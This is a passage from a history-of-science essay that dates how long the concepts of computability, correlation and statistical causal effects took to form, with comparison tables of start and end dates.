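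Turing, at Cambridge, started from a person doing sums on squared paper. *On Computable Numbers* (Turing, 1936) describes a machine that reads one square of a paper tape at a time. The symbol on the square and the machine's internal state determine what it writes, where it moves and which state comes next. Turing argued that such a machine can do any calculation a person can do by rote, because the person can also distinguish only finitely many symbols, has only finitely many relevant states of mind, and can see only a limited number of squares at a glance.

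Post (1936), in *Finite Combinatory Processes*, imagined a worker in an endless row of boxes. The worker can mark a box, erase a mark, step left or right, and check whether a box has a mark, and does all this by following a numbered list of directions. To add 1 to 3, we mark the first three boxes to the right of the starting point and give four directions:

1. Move one box to the right.
2. If the box has a mark, go back to direction 1. If not, go on to direction 3.
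3. Mark the box.
4. Stop.

The worker in Post's paper walks past three marked boxes and marks the fourth. According to an editor's note in the journal, Post wrote the paper entirely independently of Turing's.

Church and Kleene proved that λ-formulas and recursive equations define exactly the same functions. Turing learned of Church's proposal while preparing his own paper. According to *Mathematical works of Vladimir A. Uspensky* (2020), he added an appendix in August 1936 sketching a proof that his machines and Church's λ-formulas were equivalent. Post said only that he expected his version to agree with recursiveness, and later work confirmed this.

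### How Church used the definition

The substitutions in some λ-formulas never end. If we had a mechanical method for identifying these formulas, we could list the others as A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, and define a new function *E*. To find *E*(*n*), we apply Aₙ to *n*. If the result is a number, *E*(*n*) is that number plus one. Otherwise, *E*(*n*) is 1.

The supposed method would let us calculate every value of *E*. By Church's definition, some λ-formula must then express *E*, and Church showed that this formula would be on the list. But *E* differs from each formula Aₙ at n, so no formula on the list can express it. The supposed method therefore does not exist.

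The definition rules out the objection that *E* is a new kind of calculation that λ-formulas can't express. A solution to the decision problem would have provided the impossible method, so the decision problem has no solution either. Church (1936), in *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem*, extended the result to Hilbert and Ackermann's first-order logic, and Turing independently reached the same conclusion using his machines.

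In 1965 the logician Martin Davis pointed out that a theorem Gödel published in 1931 already implied this negative answer. But nobody in 1931 could have turned the theorem into a statement about all possible methods, because there was still no definition of a method.

### Agreement as evidence, and Gödel's doubts

Church thought the agreement between two such different definitions was a reason to believe they captured the ordinary idea of calculation. A plausible definition can easily be too narrow. In 1923 Thoralf Skolem introduced what we now call the primitive recursive functions, and for some time these seemed to include everything computable. Then in 1928 Ackermann published a function that anyone could compute by following the rules, but that was not primitive recursive. If Church's and Turing's definitions had also been too narrow, both would have had to leave out exactly the same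 functions, which would have been quite a coincidence.

Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, find this argument weak. They quote Georg Kreisel, who asked what rules out a systematic error. The definitions were also less independent than they look. Church based his version of recursiveness on lectures Gödel gave at Princeton in 1934, and Post had read Church's paper. Turing's work is the best evidence of independence, since he had his machines before he knew of Church's proposal. But all the definitions treat calculation as a series of separate steps with separate symbols, so they would share any error in that assumption.

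In 1934 Gödel doubted that even his own notion of recursion covered every case of calculability, and he suggested that it might be better to start from axioms for it. In November 1935 Church wrote to Kleene that Gödel regarded the proposal to use λ-definability as "thoroughly unsatisfactory". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) reports that Gödel changed his mind after he saw Turing's analysis, which he later called correct "beyond any doubt". *The Incomputable Alan Turing* (2012) cites Gödel's friend Hao Wang, who reported that Gödel treated Turing's paper as the definitive work on the subject and did not mention Church or Post in that context.

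Turing's account of what a person does when calculating seems to have persuaded Gödel more than the agreement between definitions did. Church conceded that Turing's definition had the advantage of being obviously right. Gödel still valued the agreement, because the computable functions are the same in every system anyone has proposed, whereas whether a statement is provable depends on the axioms we use.

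Post objected to calling Church's proposal a definition. He regarded it as a working hypothesis about what human beings can calculate, which further evidence might turn into something like a natural law. If he was right, the question can never be completely settled. The concept's formation still has an early end date under a rule that requires only a definition people still teach.

These disagreements hardly affect the end date. Church's paper came out in April 1936, and Turing's had appeared in full by January 1937, so someone who accepts only Turing's definition would move the end by less than a year. Church and Kleene had been working with λ-definable functions since the winter of 1931–32, as part of a system of logic that turned out to be inconsistent. But at that time they were not offering these functions as a definition of what people can calculate.

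### Leibniz's wish and Hilbert's question

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz demonstrated a calculating machine in London and Paris in 1673. He hoped to settle disputes in physics, metaphysics and even ethics by calculation. The people involved would translate their claims into numbers and work out who was right. In 1679 he wrote of an *ars inveniendi*, a method for discovering new truths. The website *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* mentions a history by Davis subtitled *the road from Leibniz to Turing*, so historians have proposed Leibniz as a precursor.

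One could date the start even earlier, to around 1300, when the Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull imagined a general technique for answering questions and illustrated it with rotating discs. Leibniz knew of Llull's idea but thought Llull had only "scraped the skin off" it. Starting with Llull would mean the concept took more than 600 years to form.

Leibniz has the better claim, because Hilbert and Ackermann credited him on the first page of their textbook with the idea of mathematical logic. He wanted a method that would answer every question, which is the ambition behind the decision problem. But he did not ask what such a method could not do. That question came much later, and it required a definition of computability. The results of 1936 imply that his method is impossible even for mathematics alone.

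Hilbert's tenth problem, which he presented in Paris in 1900, is much closer. It concerns whole-number solutions to equations like 3*x* + 5*y* = 1. One solution to this equation is *x* = 2 and *y* = −1, but 2*x* + 4*y* = 7 has none, because the left side is always even. Hilbert asked for a process that would decide, in finitely many operations, whether any such equation has a whole-number solution. If mathematicians had found one, they would not have needed to define what counts as a process. In 1970 they completed a proof that no such process exists, which relied on the concept from 1936.

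Charles Sanders Peirce may have been the first to look for a decision method for something like first-order logic, in notes for lectures he gave in 1903. He described his method for a simpler logic as a routine that a machine could carry out. Like Hilbert, he seems not to have doubted that the harder logic had a method too.

In a 1917 lecture in Zurich, Hilbert called for a study of the concept of "decidability by a finite number of operations". 1917 is the strongest rival to 1928 as the starting date, because he was asking about the concept itself. His lecture also shows that someone could see the value of analysing the concept without suspecting a negative answer, though nobody had produced an analysis by 1931. His student Heinrich Behmann stated a general decision problem in 1921 and specified that the solution must be purely mechanical.

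The start can be dated to 1928 because Hilbert and Ackermann stated the decision problem that year for first-order logic, the system for which Church and Turing answered it. By then von Neumann and Hardy also doubted that there was a method, which was a reason to want a definition of one. But 1917 is the better date if the question is what a mechanical method is, rather than whether there is one for first-order logic.

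### Whether axioms finished the work later

A minority view puts the end decades later, because in 1936 nobody had proved the claim, now called the Church–Turing thesis, that the definitions include every mechanical method. Gödel's suggestion of using axioms may offer a way to prove it, and several logicians have tried.

Robin Gandy, Turing's only PhD student, noticed that Turing's argument was about a person who deals with a few symbols at a time. A machine with many parts working at once might change any number of symbols in one step. In 1980 Gandy set out four axioms for mechanical devices, including parallel ones, and proved that a Turing machine can compute anything that a device obeying them can.

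Dershowitz and Gurevich were not satisfied with the details of Turing's argument either. They wondered, for example, whether we can always translate the things an algorithm works on into strings of symbols, since a method for finding a route might work directly with towns and roads. They assumed instead that an algorithm goes through a series of states. Each state is a mathematical structure, and it makes no difference what we call the objects in it. A fixed, finite description governs every step, and the algorithm starts with only operations that are undeniably computable. From these four assumptions they proved that every function on numbers that such an algorithm computes is recursive.

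The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a proof like this convinces only those who already accept that the axioms describe calculation correctly. That seems right, though four separate assumptions are easier to examine than one large claim. It matters more for the date that neither Gandy nor Dershowitz and Gurevich changed which functions count as computable. By the test used for entropy, they explained the concept without reopening it. Counting from 1928, the concept would have taken 52 years to form if the end were Gandy's work, or 80 years if it were Dershowitz and Gurevich's.

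### Dating computability

| | Early end: Church, Turing and Post, 1936 | Late end: Kleene's textbook, 1952 |
|---|---|---|
| Late start: Hilbert and Ackermann, 1928 | 8 years | 24 years |
| If Hilbert's lecture is the start, 1917 | 19 years | 35 years |
| If the tenth problem is the start, 1900 | 36 years | 52 years |
| Early start: Leibniz, 1679 | 257 years | 273 years |

The late end is less certain than the early one. Turing wrote in 1948 that logicians now agreed on the definition, which would make 1952 slightly too late. But the *Scrapbook* credits Davis's 1958 textbook with doing much to spread Turing's work, and *Martin Davis* (2025) describes a dramatic change of perspective from "recursive function theory" to "computability theory". Kleene's 1952 book, which named Church's thesis and collected the evidence for it, is a reasonable choice between these dates.

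Kleene's book also extended the thesis to methods that give no answer for some inputs. For example, we could search the odd numbers in order for a multiple of a given number. If the number is 5, we soon find one, but if it is 6, the search never ends, because every multiple of 6 is even.

The longest duration in the table is about 34 times the shortest, a slightly higher ratio than for energy. Almost all of the difference comes from the choice of start date. Unlike Leibniz, von Neumann needed a definition, so the most useful figure is probably the 11 years from his completed paper in 1925 to the definitions of 1936.

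Post's unpublished work complicates this. In the early 1920s he devised a system that he later compared to Turing's universal machine, a single machine that can simulate all the others. He also argued that the decision problem for systems of this kind has no solution. He wrote an account around 1941, but it was not published until 1965. The early end rule excludes this work, as it excludes Scheele's unpublished work on oxygen. If we counted it, the concept would have been complete several years before Hilbert and Ackermann published their question.

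## Correlation, the same formula with and without the concept

Tall people usually have long forearms. The correlation coefficient, written *r*, measures how closely two such quantities vary together. It is 1 if they rise together along an exact straight line, −1 if one falls along such a line as the other rises, and 0 if they have no straight-line relation. The English scientist Francis Galton introduced it in 1888, but in 1846 the French naval officer Auguste Bravais had already published a formula that contains it. Leibniz wished for a universal method long before anyone had a mathematics of computability, whereas with Bravais the mathematics came first, which raises the question of whether someone can have a concept's formula without having the concept.

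### Bearings off the Algerian coast

Bravais was helping to chart the coast of Algeria in the 1830s. Bru (2019) explains in *Auguste Bravais* that the surveyors could work on land only near the large ports and elsewhere stayed on board, out of rifle range. They measured the directions of distant landmarks from the ship, and Bravais wanted to know how small errors in these directions affect the calculated position. He found that when a ship takes bearings on two landmarks, equally probable positions lie on an ellipse. Errors in position are smallest when the ship is equally far from both landmarks and their bearings differ by about 109.5 degrees. He submitted a general theory to the French Academy of Sciences in March 1838, and the Academy printed it in 1846.

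Suppose a calculated position is *x* metres too far east and *y* metres too far north. One bad measurement can spoil both coordinates, so let *x* = *m* + *n* and *y* = *m* + *p*. Here *m*, *n* and *p* are independent errors that follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, each with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of one metre. The probability density of a given pair of errors is then proportional to

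e^(−(*x*² − *xy* + *y*²)/3).

The product term, *xy*, makes an error of one metre east and one metre north about twice as likely as an error of one metre east and one metre south.

Bravais's general law, in slightly simplified notation, is

*K* e^(−(*ax*² + 2*bxy* + *cy*²)).

A modern reader can calculate the correlation coefficient from it as −*b*/√(*ac*). In the example, *a* and *c* are 1/3 and *b* is −1/6, so *r* is 0.5. *Bravais（1846）による 2 変量正規分布と相関係数の発見* (Shiina, 2016), a page-by-page commentary in Japanese, shows that one substitution turns Bravais's law into the version statisticians adopted fifty years later. Shiina thinks Bravais would be known as the founder of the correlation coefficient if he had written the law that way.

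Bravais even used the word *corrélation*, once. He explained that the same measurement errors occur in the equations for *x* and *y*, so one can't judge the two coordinates separately. He was right, but he treated this dependence as a nuisance and never asked how strong it was.

Bravais had little reason to ask, because the correlation between the coordinates of a point depends on how one draws the axes. If we measure the errors in the example towards the north-east and south-east instead of east and north, the product term disappears and the two errors are independent. He knew that he could always find such axes. A navigator can therefore remove the correlation by turning the map, and only needs to know the size and shape of the ellipse. Turning the axes would not help an anatomist, who wants to know about height and forearms, not a mixture of the two.

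### Galton's peas and parents

Galton wanted a law of heredity, partly because he hoped to improve the human race through selective breeding. In 1869 he invited mathematicians to find a formula for predicting the average characteristics of offspring from those of their parents.

Galton had no suitable measurements of people at first, so he used sweet peas. *The historical construction of correlation as a conceptual and operative instrument* (Piovani, 2007) describes how he sorted seeds by weight into seven groups, from very light to very heavy, and gave them to friends to grow. The offspring of heavy seeds were heavier than average, but less so than their parents, and the offspring of light seeds were likewise less extreme. The averages lay on a straight line. Galton called this tendency toward the average "reversion" in an 1877 lecture, and later "regression".

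By 1885 Galton also had the heights of many parents and their adult children. He combined each couple into a "mid-parent" by averaging the father's height with 1.08 times the mother's. If the mid-parents were three inches taller than average, their sons were about two inches taller. But if the sons were three inches taller than average, their mid-parents were only about one inch taller. When he joined equal frequencies in his table of heights, he got a set of ellipses. He asked J. D. Hamilton Dickson, a Cambridge mathematician, for a formula that would produce them, and published Dickson's answer in 1886. It was the same law as Bravais's, although Galton did not know Bravais's work.

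By then Galton had the formula and, unlike Bravais, was interested in how one measurement depends on another. He still lacked the concept of correlation, because he thought he was studying inheritance and had not seen that the same method works for any two traits.

### Height and forearm

The French criminologist Alphonse Bertillon identified criminals by their body measurements, which he claimed were practically independent of one another. If they weren't, each new measurement would add less information about who someone was. Galton wanted to test this claim, but according to Pearson's *Life of Francis Galton*, he was troubled because the slope of his regression line depended on the units he used.

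Galton's solution appears in *Co-relations and their Measurement, chiefly from Anthropometric Data*, which the Royal Society heard on 20 December 1888. One example uses the heights and forearm lengths of 348 men, measuring the forearm from the elbow to the tip of the middle finger. Half of the men were within 1.75 inches of the median height, 67.2 inches. Half of the 348 also had forearms within 0.56 inches of the median length, 18.05 inches.

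For each extra inch of forearm, the men were on average 2.5 inches taller, but for each extra inch of height, their forearms were on average only 0.26 inches longer. Neither number measures how closely height and forearm length are related, because heights vary about three times as much as forearm lengths.

Galton therefore measured each trait in units of its own spread, so that one unit was 1.75 inches for height and 0.56 inches for forearms. Men who were one unit taller than the middle height had forearms about 0.45 inches longer than the middle length, or 0.8 of a forearm unit. Men whose forearms were one unit longer were about 1.4 inches taller, or 0.8 of a height unit. The number is the same in both directions, and Galton called it *r*.

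This step turned regression into correlation, because people could now compare how closely any two pairs of traits were related. Forearm length is a better guide to a man's height than head length, with an *r* of 0.8 rather than 0.35. Working in inches could mislead someone about this, because an extra inch of head length went with 3.2 inches of height, while an extra inch of forearm went with only 2.5. These values of *r* also mean that men of the same height differ in forearm length only about 0.6 times as much as men in general do, and in head length 0.93 times as much.

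Galton could have found *r* in 1885. Mid-parents vary less than individuals because each is an average of two people. Correcting for this turns the slopes for parents and sons, two-thirds and one-third, into about 0.47 each. Pearson suggests that Galton did not need to do this sooner because relatives of the same sex vary in height by about the same amount, so the slope is already close to *r* and the choice of units hardly matters.

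Historians disagree about when Galton had the idea. Pearson's biography connects it with a walk in the grounds of Naworth Castle, but gives the year as 1889 in one place and 1888 in another. The paper already existed by 1889, so that year is impossible. Stigler, in *Francis Galton's Account of the Invention of Correlation* (1989), prefers a description that Galton published in 1890. In it, Galton says he was plotting heights against forearms when he noticed that the pattern looked like the one for relatives, and realized that three problems he was working on were the same problem. Stigler dates this to late 1888. Zorich, in *The History of Correlation* (2025), thinks Galton reached the idea gradually. The disagreement doesn't affect the early end date, which depends on publication.

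### Pearson gives Bravais the credit and takes it back

In 1896 Karl Pearson, a London mathematician who developed Galton's ideas, published the formula that students still learn:

*r* = *S*(*xy*) / (*n*σ₁σ₂).

Here *x* and *y* are each person's deviations from the two averages, *S* means the sum over all *n* people, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. Suppose three men differ from the average height by −2, 0 and 2 inches, and from the average forearm length by −1, 1 and 0 inches. The products *xy* add up to 2, and *n*σ₁σ₂ is 4, so *r* is 0.5.

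Pearson credited this value of *r* to Bravais, but noted that Bravais had not shown it to be the best one. He wrote that Bravais had discussed the fundamental theorems of correlation "for the first time and almost exhaustively". The credit spread quickly. Udny Yule titled a paper read in February 1897 *On the Significance of Bravais' Formulæ for Regression*, and he later repeated the claim in a widely used textbook.

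In 1920 Pearson transferred credit for the discovery from Bravais back to Galton. According to Piovani, he explained that in the 1890s he had been too excited about his own results to study earlier work, and had probably asked somebody else to look through the older papers. When he went back to Bravais's memoir, he saw that Bravais had calculated *x* and *y* from angles and other observations, which Bravais assumed to be independent, rather than measuring them directly. The product term therefore came from the geometry of the survey and not from what Pearson called an "organic" relationship between two observed quantities.

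That argument is weaker than it looks, because Galton explained correlation by saying that two traits share some of their causes, and in Bravais's memoir two coordinates share some of their errors. Shiina notices this similarity too. The better reason for denying Bravais the concept is that he never treated the strength of the relation as something to measure, as the historian Helen Walker had pointed out by 1929.

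Pearson was also not a neutral judge, since he was Galton's biographer. *Karl Pearson and the Origins of Modern Statistics* notes that in 1934 Pearson described the effect Galton's 1889 book had on him more favourably than his cautious reaction at the time justified. But Shiina's close reading of the memoir supports Pearson's verdict on Bravais. Shiina concludes that Bravais discovered the formulas for correlation but certainly did not have the modern concept.

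Denis (2000) reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks Bravais worked out the mathematics of correlation without realizing it because he had no reason to look for a relationship between variables, whereas Galton's interest in heredity and eugenics led him to look for one. Denis adds that Bravais and others who studied errors of measurement would "undoubtedly" have discovered correlation if they had wanted to show that variables depend on each other. This seems too confident, because Galton did want to show it and still needed two more years after he had Dickson's formula.

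Bru partly defends Bravais, arguing that he understood that his coordinates were dependent on some axes and independent on others, and that he developed the theory much further than his predecessors. This shows that Bravais was a better mathematician than the dispute suggests, but not that he was asking Galton's question. By Canguilhem's criterion for the reflex, Bravais did better than Descartes because he used the word "correlation" for the right phenomenon, but he lacked a definition that would let anyone measure it. Zorich even denies that Bravais meant the word in a mathematical sense.

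### Dating correlation

| | Early end: Galton, 1888 | Late end: Pearson, 1896 |
|---|---|---|
| Late start: Galton, 1877 | 11 years | 19 years |
| Early start: Bravais, 1846 | 42 years | 50 years |

Pearson's judgement of 1896 would put the start of the concept in 1846, while his judgement of 1920 would put it in 1877. He moved the start by 31 years by reading an old document more carefully, without finding a new one. Bravais has the best mathematics of the precursors considered so far, so this case shows the risk of dating the start of a concept by its formula.

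The early start could be set before 1846. Bru reports that Laplace and Gauss both studied the joint law for two errors in 1811, and that in 1818 Laplace described Galton's regression lines as averages of one quantity for a given value of the other. Pearson pointed to an 1823 work by Gauss. Starting with Laplace in 1818 would add 28 years to the bottom row. But Piovani notes that people who propose such predecessors usually credit them with the mathematical tools, while those who propose Bravais believe he discussed correlation itself. 1846 is therefore the better choice, though Bravais had finished the memoir by 1838.

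The late start, 1877, is harder to defend. Galton was then asking how far offspring resemble their parents, only one case of the question *r* answers. His appeal to mathematicians in 1869 was about the same case, and counting from it would make the shortest duration 19 years instead of 11. If only the general question counts, the start moves to 1888, when he first asked it in print and answered it in the same paper, as Mayer did with energy. The 11 years are still a fair measure of how long he took to get from a special case to the general concept.

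Galton's 1888 definition was incomplete. He used medians instead of averages and did not consider negative correlations, which the zoologist Walter Weldon introduced in 1892. According to Pearson's biography, Galton also probably did not realize that two quantities can be related even when *r* is zero. For example, the numbers −1, 0 and 1 determine their squares, but the correlation between them and their squares is zero. The definition still counts as essentially correct, because students continue to learn that *r* is the slope of the regression line when each quantity is measured in units of its own spread.

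1896 is a good date for the formula but somewhat early for general use. The part of the *Oxford English Dictionary* covering the letter C came out in 1893 without Galton's sense of "correlation". Zorich finds that scientists ignored the coefficient at first, but that a few biologists, economists and mathematicians took it up within a few years. Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* (1911), would be a safer sign that the concept was in general use. Using 1911 as the latest end date would add 15 years, making the longest duration 65 years.

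## Causal effects in statistics, defined in 1923 and revived in the 1970s

The causal effect of a treatment on a person or thing is the difference between what happens under that treatment and what would have happened under a different one. For example, a drug's effect on a patient's fever is the difference between her temperature tonight if she takes the drug and her temperature if she doesn't. A correlation does not measure this effect, because people with a fever are more likely to take the drug, so those who take it may have higher temperatures even if it works.

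The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman published a definition of causal effects in 1923. Few people used it outside the design of experiments until the American statistician Donald Rubin applied it more widely in 1974. Both dates are fairly certain, but it is unclear whether the 51 years between them should count as part of the time the concept took to form.

### Two plots and two varieties

Suppose a farmer wants to compare two varieties of wheat, A and B, on two plots. The table shows how many sacks each plot would yield with each variety.

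| | Yield with A | Yield with B | Causal effect of A rather than B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot 1, good soil | 30 | 26 | 4 |
| Plot 2, poor soil | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Average | 25 | 22 | 3 |

Each plot can grow only one variety in a season, so the farmer never sees both yields for the same plot. If A goes on plot 1 and B on plot 2, the farmer sees yields of 30 and 18. The 26 and the 20 are what the plots would have produced with the other variety. Statisticians now call all four numbers potential outcomes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls the impossibility of observing both outcomes for one unit, such as a plot or a patient, the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference".

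The farmer can avoid the problem by estimating only the average effect and tossing a coin to decide which plot gets A. If A lands on plot 1, the observed difference is 30 − 18 = 12. If it lands on plot 2, the difference is 20 − 26 = −6. Both are far from the true average effect, but their average, 3, equals it. With hundreds of plots, a single random allocation will usually come close. A farmer who always gives A the better soil will get 12 every year, however many years the trial runs.

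### Neyman's urns

Neyman did this work in 1921 and 1922 at an agricultural institute in Bydgoszcz, in northern Poland. The English translation is Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*, under the surname he then used. He imagined one urn for each variety, with one ball in it for each plot. Each ball is labeled with the "unknown potential yield" of that variety on that plot. When someone draws a ball from one urn, the balls for the same plot disappear from all the others. Neyman showed that the difference between the average yields on the balls drawn is, on average, the true difference between the varieties.

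He also worked out how much this difference varies from one draw to another. The farmer's two possible results, 12 and −6, are each 9 away from their average, 3, so the variance is 81. The usual formula, which treats the two groups of plots as independent samples, gives 82 for the full table. The extra 1 arises because A's advantage is 4 sacks on one plot and 2 on the other. If the advantage were the same on every plot, the two figures would agree.

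Neyman found that the correct figure depends on the correlation between the two varieties' yields on the same plot, which can't be calculated because nobody observes both yields. He advised assuming that the correlation is 1, and concluded that the method was inaccurate. Lin, Dudoit and colleagues (2024), in *From urn models to box models*, take a more positive view because the usual formula tends to overstate the uncertainty rather than understate it.

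The early end seems to belong at 1923, although Neyman does not discuss causation in his paper and compares average yields, not the two yields of a single plot. His notation already includes both yields for every plot, and the difference between his two averages (25 − 22) equals the average of the differences for the individual plots. A stricter reader could put the early end at 1958, when, according to Holland, the statistician D. R. Cox wrote out the difference for a single unit and called it the "true treatment effect".

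### How dormant the idea was

The paper had very few readers. It was in Polish with a German summary, and no English translation appeared until 1990. Lin and colleagues found that Henry Scheffé mentioned it in a footnote to his 1959 textbook, but that eleven other textbooks from the 1950s, including two by Neyman, did not mention it.

The idea was better known than the paper. In March 1935 Neyman presented it in English to a section of the Royal Statistical Society, where he clashed with R. A. Fisher, the founder of the modern theory of experimental design. Neyman wanted to test whether two treatments had the same average yield over the whole field. Fisher wanted to test whether the choice of treatment made no difference on any plot. In a field of two plots, if treatment A yielded 3 sacks more than treatment B on one plot and 3 fewer on the other, Neyman's hypothesis would be true and Fisher's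 false. Stating this disagreement requires considering what the same plot would yield under each treatment.

Others later used the idea. Holland finds it in a 1952 book by Oscar Kempthorne as well as in Cox's. A 1970 textbook by Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann, which Lin and colleagues quote, defines the effect of a treatment on a single subject. If a storm would bring 2.4 inches of rain without cloud seeding and 2.7 inches with it, the effect of seeding on that storm is 0.3 inches.

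This work was about experiments, and the quarrel of 1935 may have kept the idea from spreading further. *Reconsidering the Fundamental Contributions of Fisher and Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling* (Fienberg and Tanur, 1996) describes how Neyman afterwards claimed the theory of sampling while Fisher kept experiments. According to Holland, Fisher never dealt directly with the idea that a unit has several possible responses. The leading authority on experiments therefore didn't use Neyman's notation.

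When researchers could not assign the treatment themselves, even statisticians who knew the notation went back to writing down only what they had observed. In 1957 Fisher argued that smokers might differ genetically from non-smokers in a way that also affected their risk of lung cancer. This is the same problem as when the farmer always gives A the better soil. Fisher's critics replied that lung cancer was more common among heavier smokers and less common among people who had stopped. They had a good case, but the question was what would have happened to the smokers if they had not smoked, and statisticians had no standard notation for that in observational studies.

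### Rubin's extension and the argument over credit

Rubin's 1974 paper gave every unit a potential outcome under each treatment, whether or not the treatments were assigned at random. Researchers could then ask how each unit came to get its treatment. Suppose many farmers grow varieties A and B, and tend to sow A on good soil. We can compare the varieties separately on good soil and on poor soil, then average the two differences. This works if, among plots with the same soil, the choice of variety was unrelated to how well each variety would have done. We usually cannot confirm that assumption from the data, but we can state it. The Incidental Economist's *Methods (kinda)* reports Rubin's view that the older notation, which had a symbol only for the observed outcome, had made such clarity impossible.

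In 1986 Holland named the approach "Rubin's model", although he expected Rubin to object that the ideas had been around since Fisher. Holland had traced the explicit idea back only to Neyman's 1935 paper, and he believed Rubin was the first to apply it to the study of causation.

Four years later Dorota Dabrowska and Terence Speed published their translation of part of the 1923 paper, with a comment by Rubin. Rubin thanked them for clarifying the debt that statisticians interested in causal inference owe to Neyman. He credited Neyman with the original definition of causal effects in randomized experiments, and treated studies without randomization, the subject of his own contribution, as a later extension. This division is fair, because Neyman had the idea of potential yields but his urn model doesn't cover a farmer who chooses where to plant.

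Rubin also credited Neyman with proposing the completely randomized experiment, which is more doubtful. Speed and his co-authors wrote in 2024 that Neyman did not literally propose randomization, though his urns are mathematically equivalent to it. Neyman himself declined the credit in a statement quoted by Fienberg and Tanur, saying that he had treated randomization as a condition for applying probability theory, and that it was Fisher who saw that an experiment has little value without it. Fienberg and Tanur agree with Rubin that Neyman could reasonably have claimed priority. Neyman's own account seems more accurate, because the translated section contains no instruction to draw lots for the plots. This dispute doesn't affect the date of the definition, because the meaning of the table of potential yields doesn't depend on randomization.

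### Hume, Mill and Yule

In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote that a cause is an object followed by another, "where, if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* presents this as a general account of causality in terms of what would otherwise have happened. The sentence does sound like the modern definition, but Hume offered it as another way of saying that objects like the first are always followed by objects like the second, which is a claim about what we observe. Holland concludes that Hume's analysis completely lacks the idea that a cause could have been different. That conclusion is too strong for this sentence, though it fits the rest of Hume's account well.

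Holland prefers John Stuart Mill as a precursor. In 1843 Mill advised investigators to subtract from a phenomenon the part they already knew to be the effect of certain causes, and to attribute the rest to the remaining causes. If we know what a plot yields with water alone and with both water and manure, the difference is the effect of the manure. Holland calls this a "nearly explicit" statement of the definition. Mill is the better precursor because he subtracts one outcome from another. However, he did not seriously consider that the effect might vary from plot to plot. Neyman needed averages because of this variation.

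Unlike either of them, Udny Yule was trying to measure an effect from statistics when he published a study of the causes of changes in pauperism in England in 1899. He used the correlation methods of Galton and Pearson. Local authorities could support the poor in workhouses or in their own homes, and Yule wanted to know whether support at home increased the number of paupers. He found that support at home and pauperism rose and fell together, even after he allowed for changes in population and in the proportion of old people. He described part of the change in pauperism as "due to" the change in policy, but added in a footnote that, strictly speaking, this should read "associated with".

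Yule's footnote makes 1899 a reasonable late start date. He asked a causal question about observational data and knew that his answer fell short. He had no way to refer to the number of paupers the same district would have had under the other policy. But he did not ask what a causal effect is, so he is a weaker choice than Berkeley was for the derivative.

### Dating causal effects

| | Early end: Neyman, 1923 | Late end: Rubin, 1974 |
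|---|---|---|
| Late start: Yule, 1899 | 24 years | 75 years |
| If Mill is the start, 1843 | 80 years | 131 years |
| Early start: Hume, 1748 | 175 years | 226 years |

The argument for leaving out the dormant years is that an idea makes no progress while nobody is working on it, so the total time elapsed is a poor measure of how hard the idea was to develop. How much leaving them out shortens the total depends on which years we call dormant.

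| Years left out | Yule to Rubin | Hume to Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 years | 226 years |
| 1923 to 1935, before Neyman presented the idea in English | 63 years | 214 years |
| 1923 to 1974 | 24 years | 175 years |

Leaving out all 51 years gives the same durations as ending with Neyman, so it amounts to choosing the early end. One could also call the 151 years from Hume to Yule dormant, since hardly anyone was trying to measure causal effects from statistics. With both gaps removed, all four combinations of start (Hume or Yule) and end (Neyman or Rubin) would give 24 years. The choice of rule matters less as we remove more gaps, but only because we have decided in advance that the long durations are not real.

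The period from 1923 to 1974 also doesn't seem to have been entirely idle. Neyman, Kempthorne and Cox all knew that a plot has a different possible yield under each treatment, but none of them extended the idea to studies without randomization. Rubin's paper came out 16 years before the English version of Neyman's, so the lack of a translation can't explain the delay. At least some of those years passed because a further step was missing. The strongest case for subtracting idle years covers only the 12 years before 1935.

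Another problem with the 24 years from Yule to Neyman is that they connect a question about poor relief to an answer about crops. Neyman's definition specified what Yule was looking for, but not how to find it in figures that no experimenter had controlled. The 75 years from Yule to Rubin, or 63 without the early dormant period, are a better measure of how long statisticians with Yule's problem had to wait.

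The late end could be later than 1974. In 1986 James Robins extended the approach to treatments that change over time, and counting this as a change of scope would add 12 years. Requiring general use would put the end later still. Lin and colleagues believe that most statistics textbooks still left out potential outcomes in 2024, 125 years after Yule's study. Textbook coverage is a strict test, since researchers in several fields had already been using the concept for decades, but it would suit someone who wants to know when students can expect to learn it in a first course.

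## The durations compared across physics, mathematics and statistics

For the other five concepts from physics, mathematics and statistics, the gap between the shortest and longest durations is as large, or nearly as large, as it is for causal effects. The median duration for all six is 13 years under one pair of dating rules and almost 200 years under another. Most of that difference comes from the choice of starting point.

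| Concept | Early start | Late start | Early end | Late end | Late start to early end | Late start to late end | Early start to early end | Early start to late end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1686 | 1842 | 1847 | 1853 | 5 | 11 | 161 | 167 |
| Entropy | 1824 | 1850 | 1865 | 1877 | 15 | 27 | 41 | 53 |
| Derivative | 1637 | 1734 | 1823 | 1861 | 89 | 127 | 186 | 224 |
| Computability | 1679 | 1928 | 1936 | 1952 | 8 | 24 | 257 | 273 |
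| Correlation | 1846 | 1877 | 1888 | 1896 | 11 | 19 | 42 | 50 |
| Causal effect | 1748 | 1899 | 1923 | 1974 | 24 | 75 | 175 | 226 |
| Median | | | | | 13 | 25.5 | 168 | 195.5 |

If we used the safer late end dates, 1872 for the derivative and 1911 for correlation, the median time between late start and late end would rise from 25.5 to 30.5 years. The median between early start and late end would rise by only one year.

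The table excludes oxygen and the reflex because they belong to chemistry and physiology. Adding them would leave three of the four medians unchanged and raise the other from 25.5 to 32.5. The three medians would stay the same partly by luck, because in each of those columns one new duration falls below the median and the other above it.

### Moving the start and moving the end

The choice of start date affects the median duration much more than the choice of end date. If we stop at the first lasting definition, moving the start from the first explicit question back to the first precursor raises the median from 13 years to 168, about thirteenfold. With the late end date, the same move raises it almost eightfold. Moving the end from the first lasting definition to the late end date doubles the median if we count from the first explicit question, and adds about a sixth if we count from the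 first precursor.

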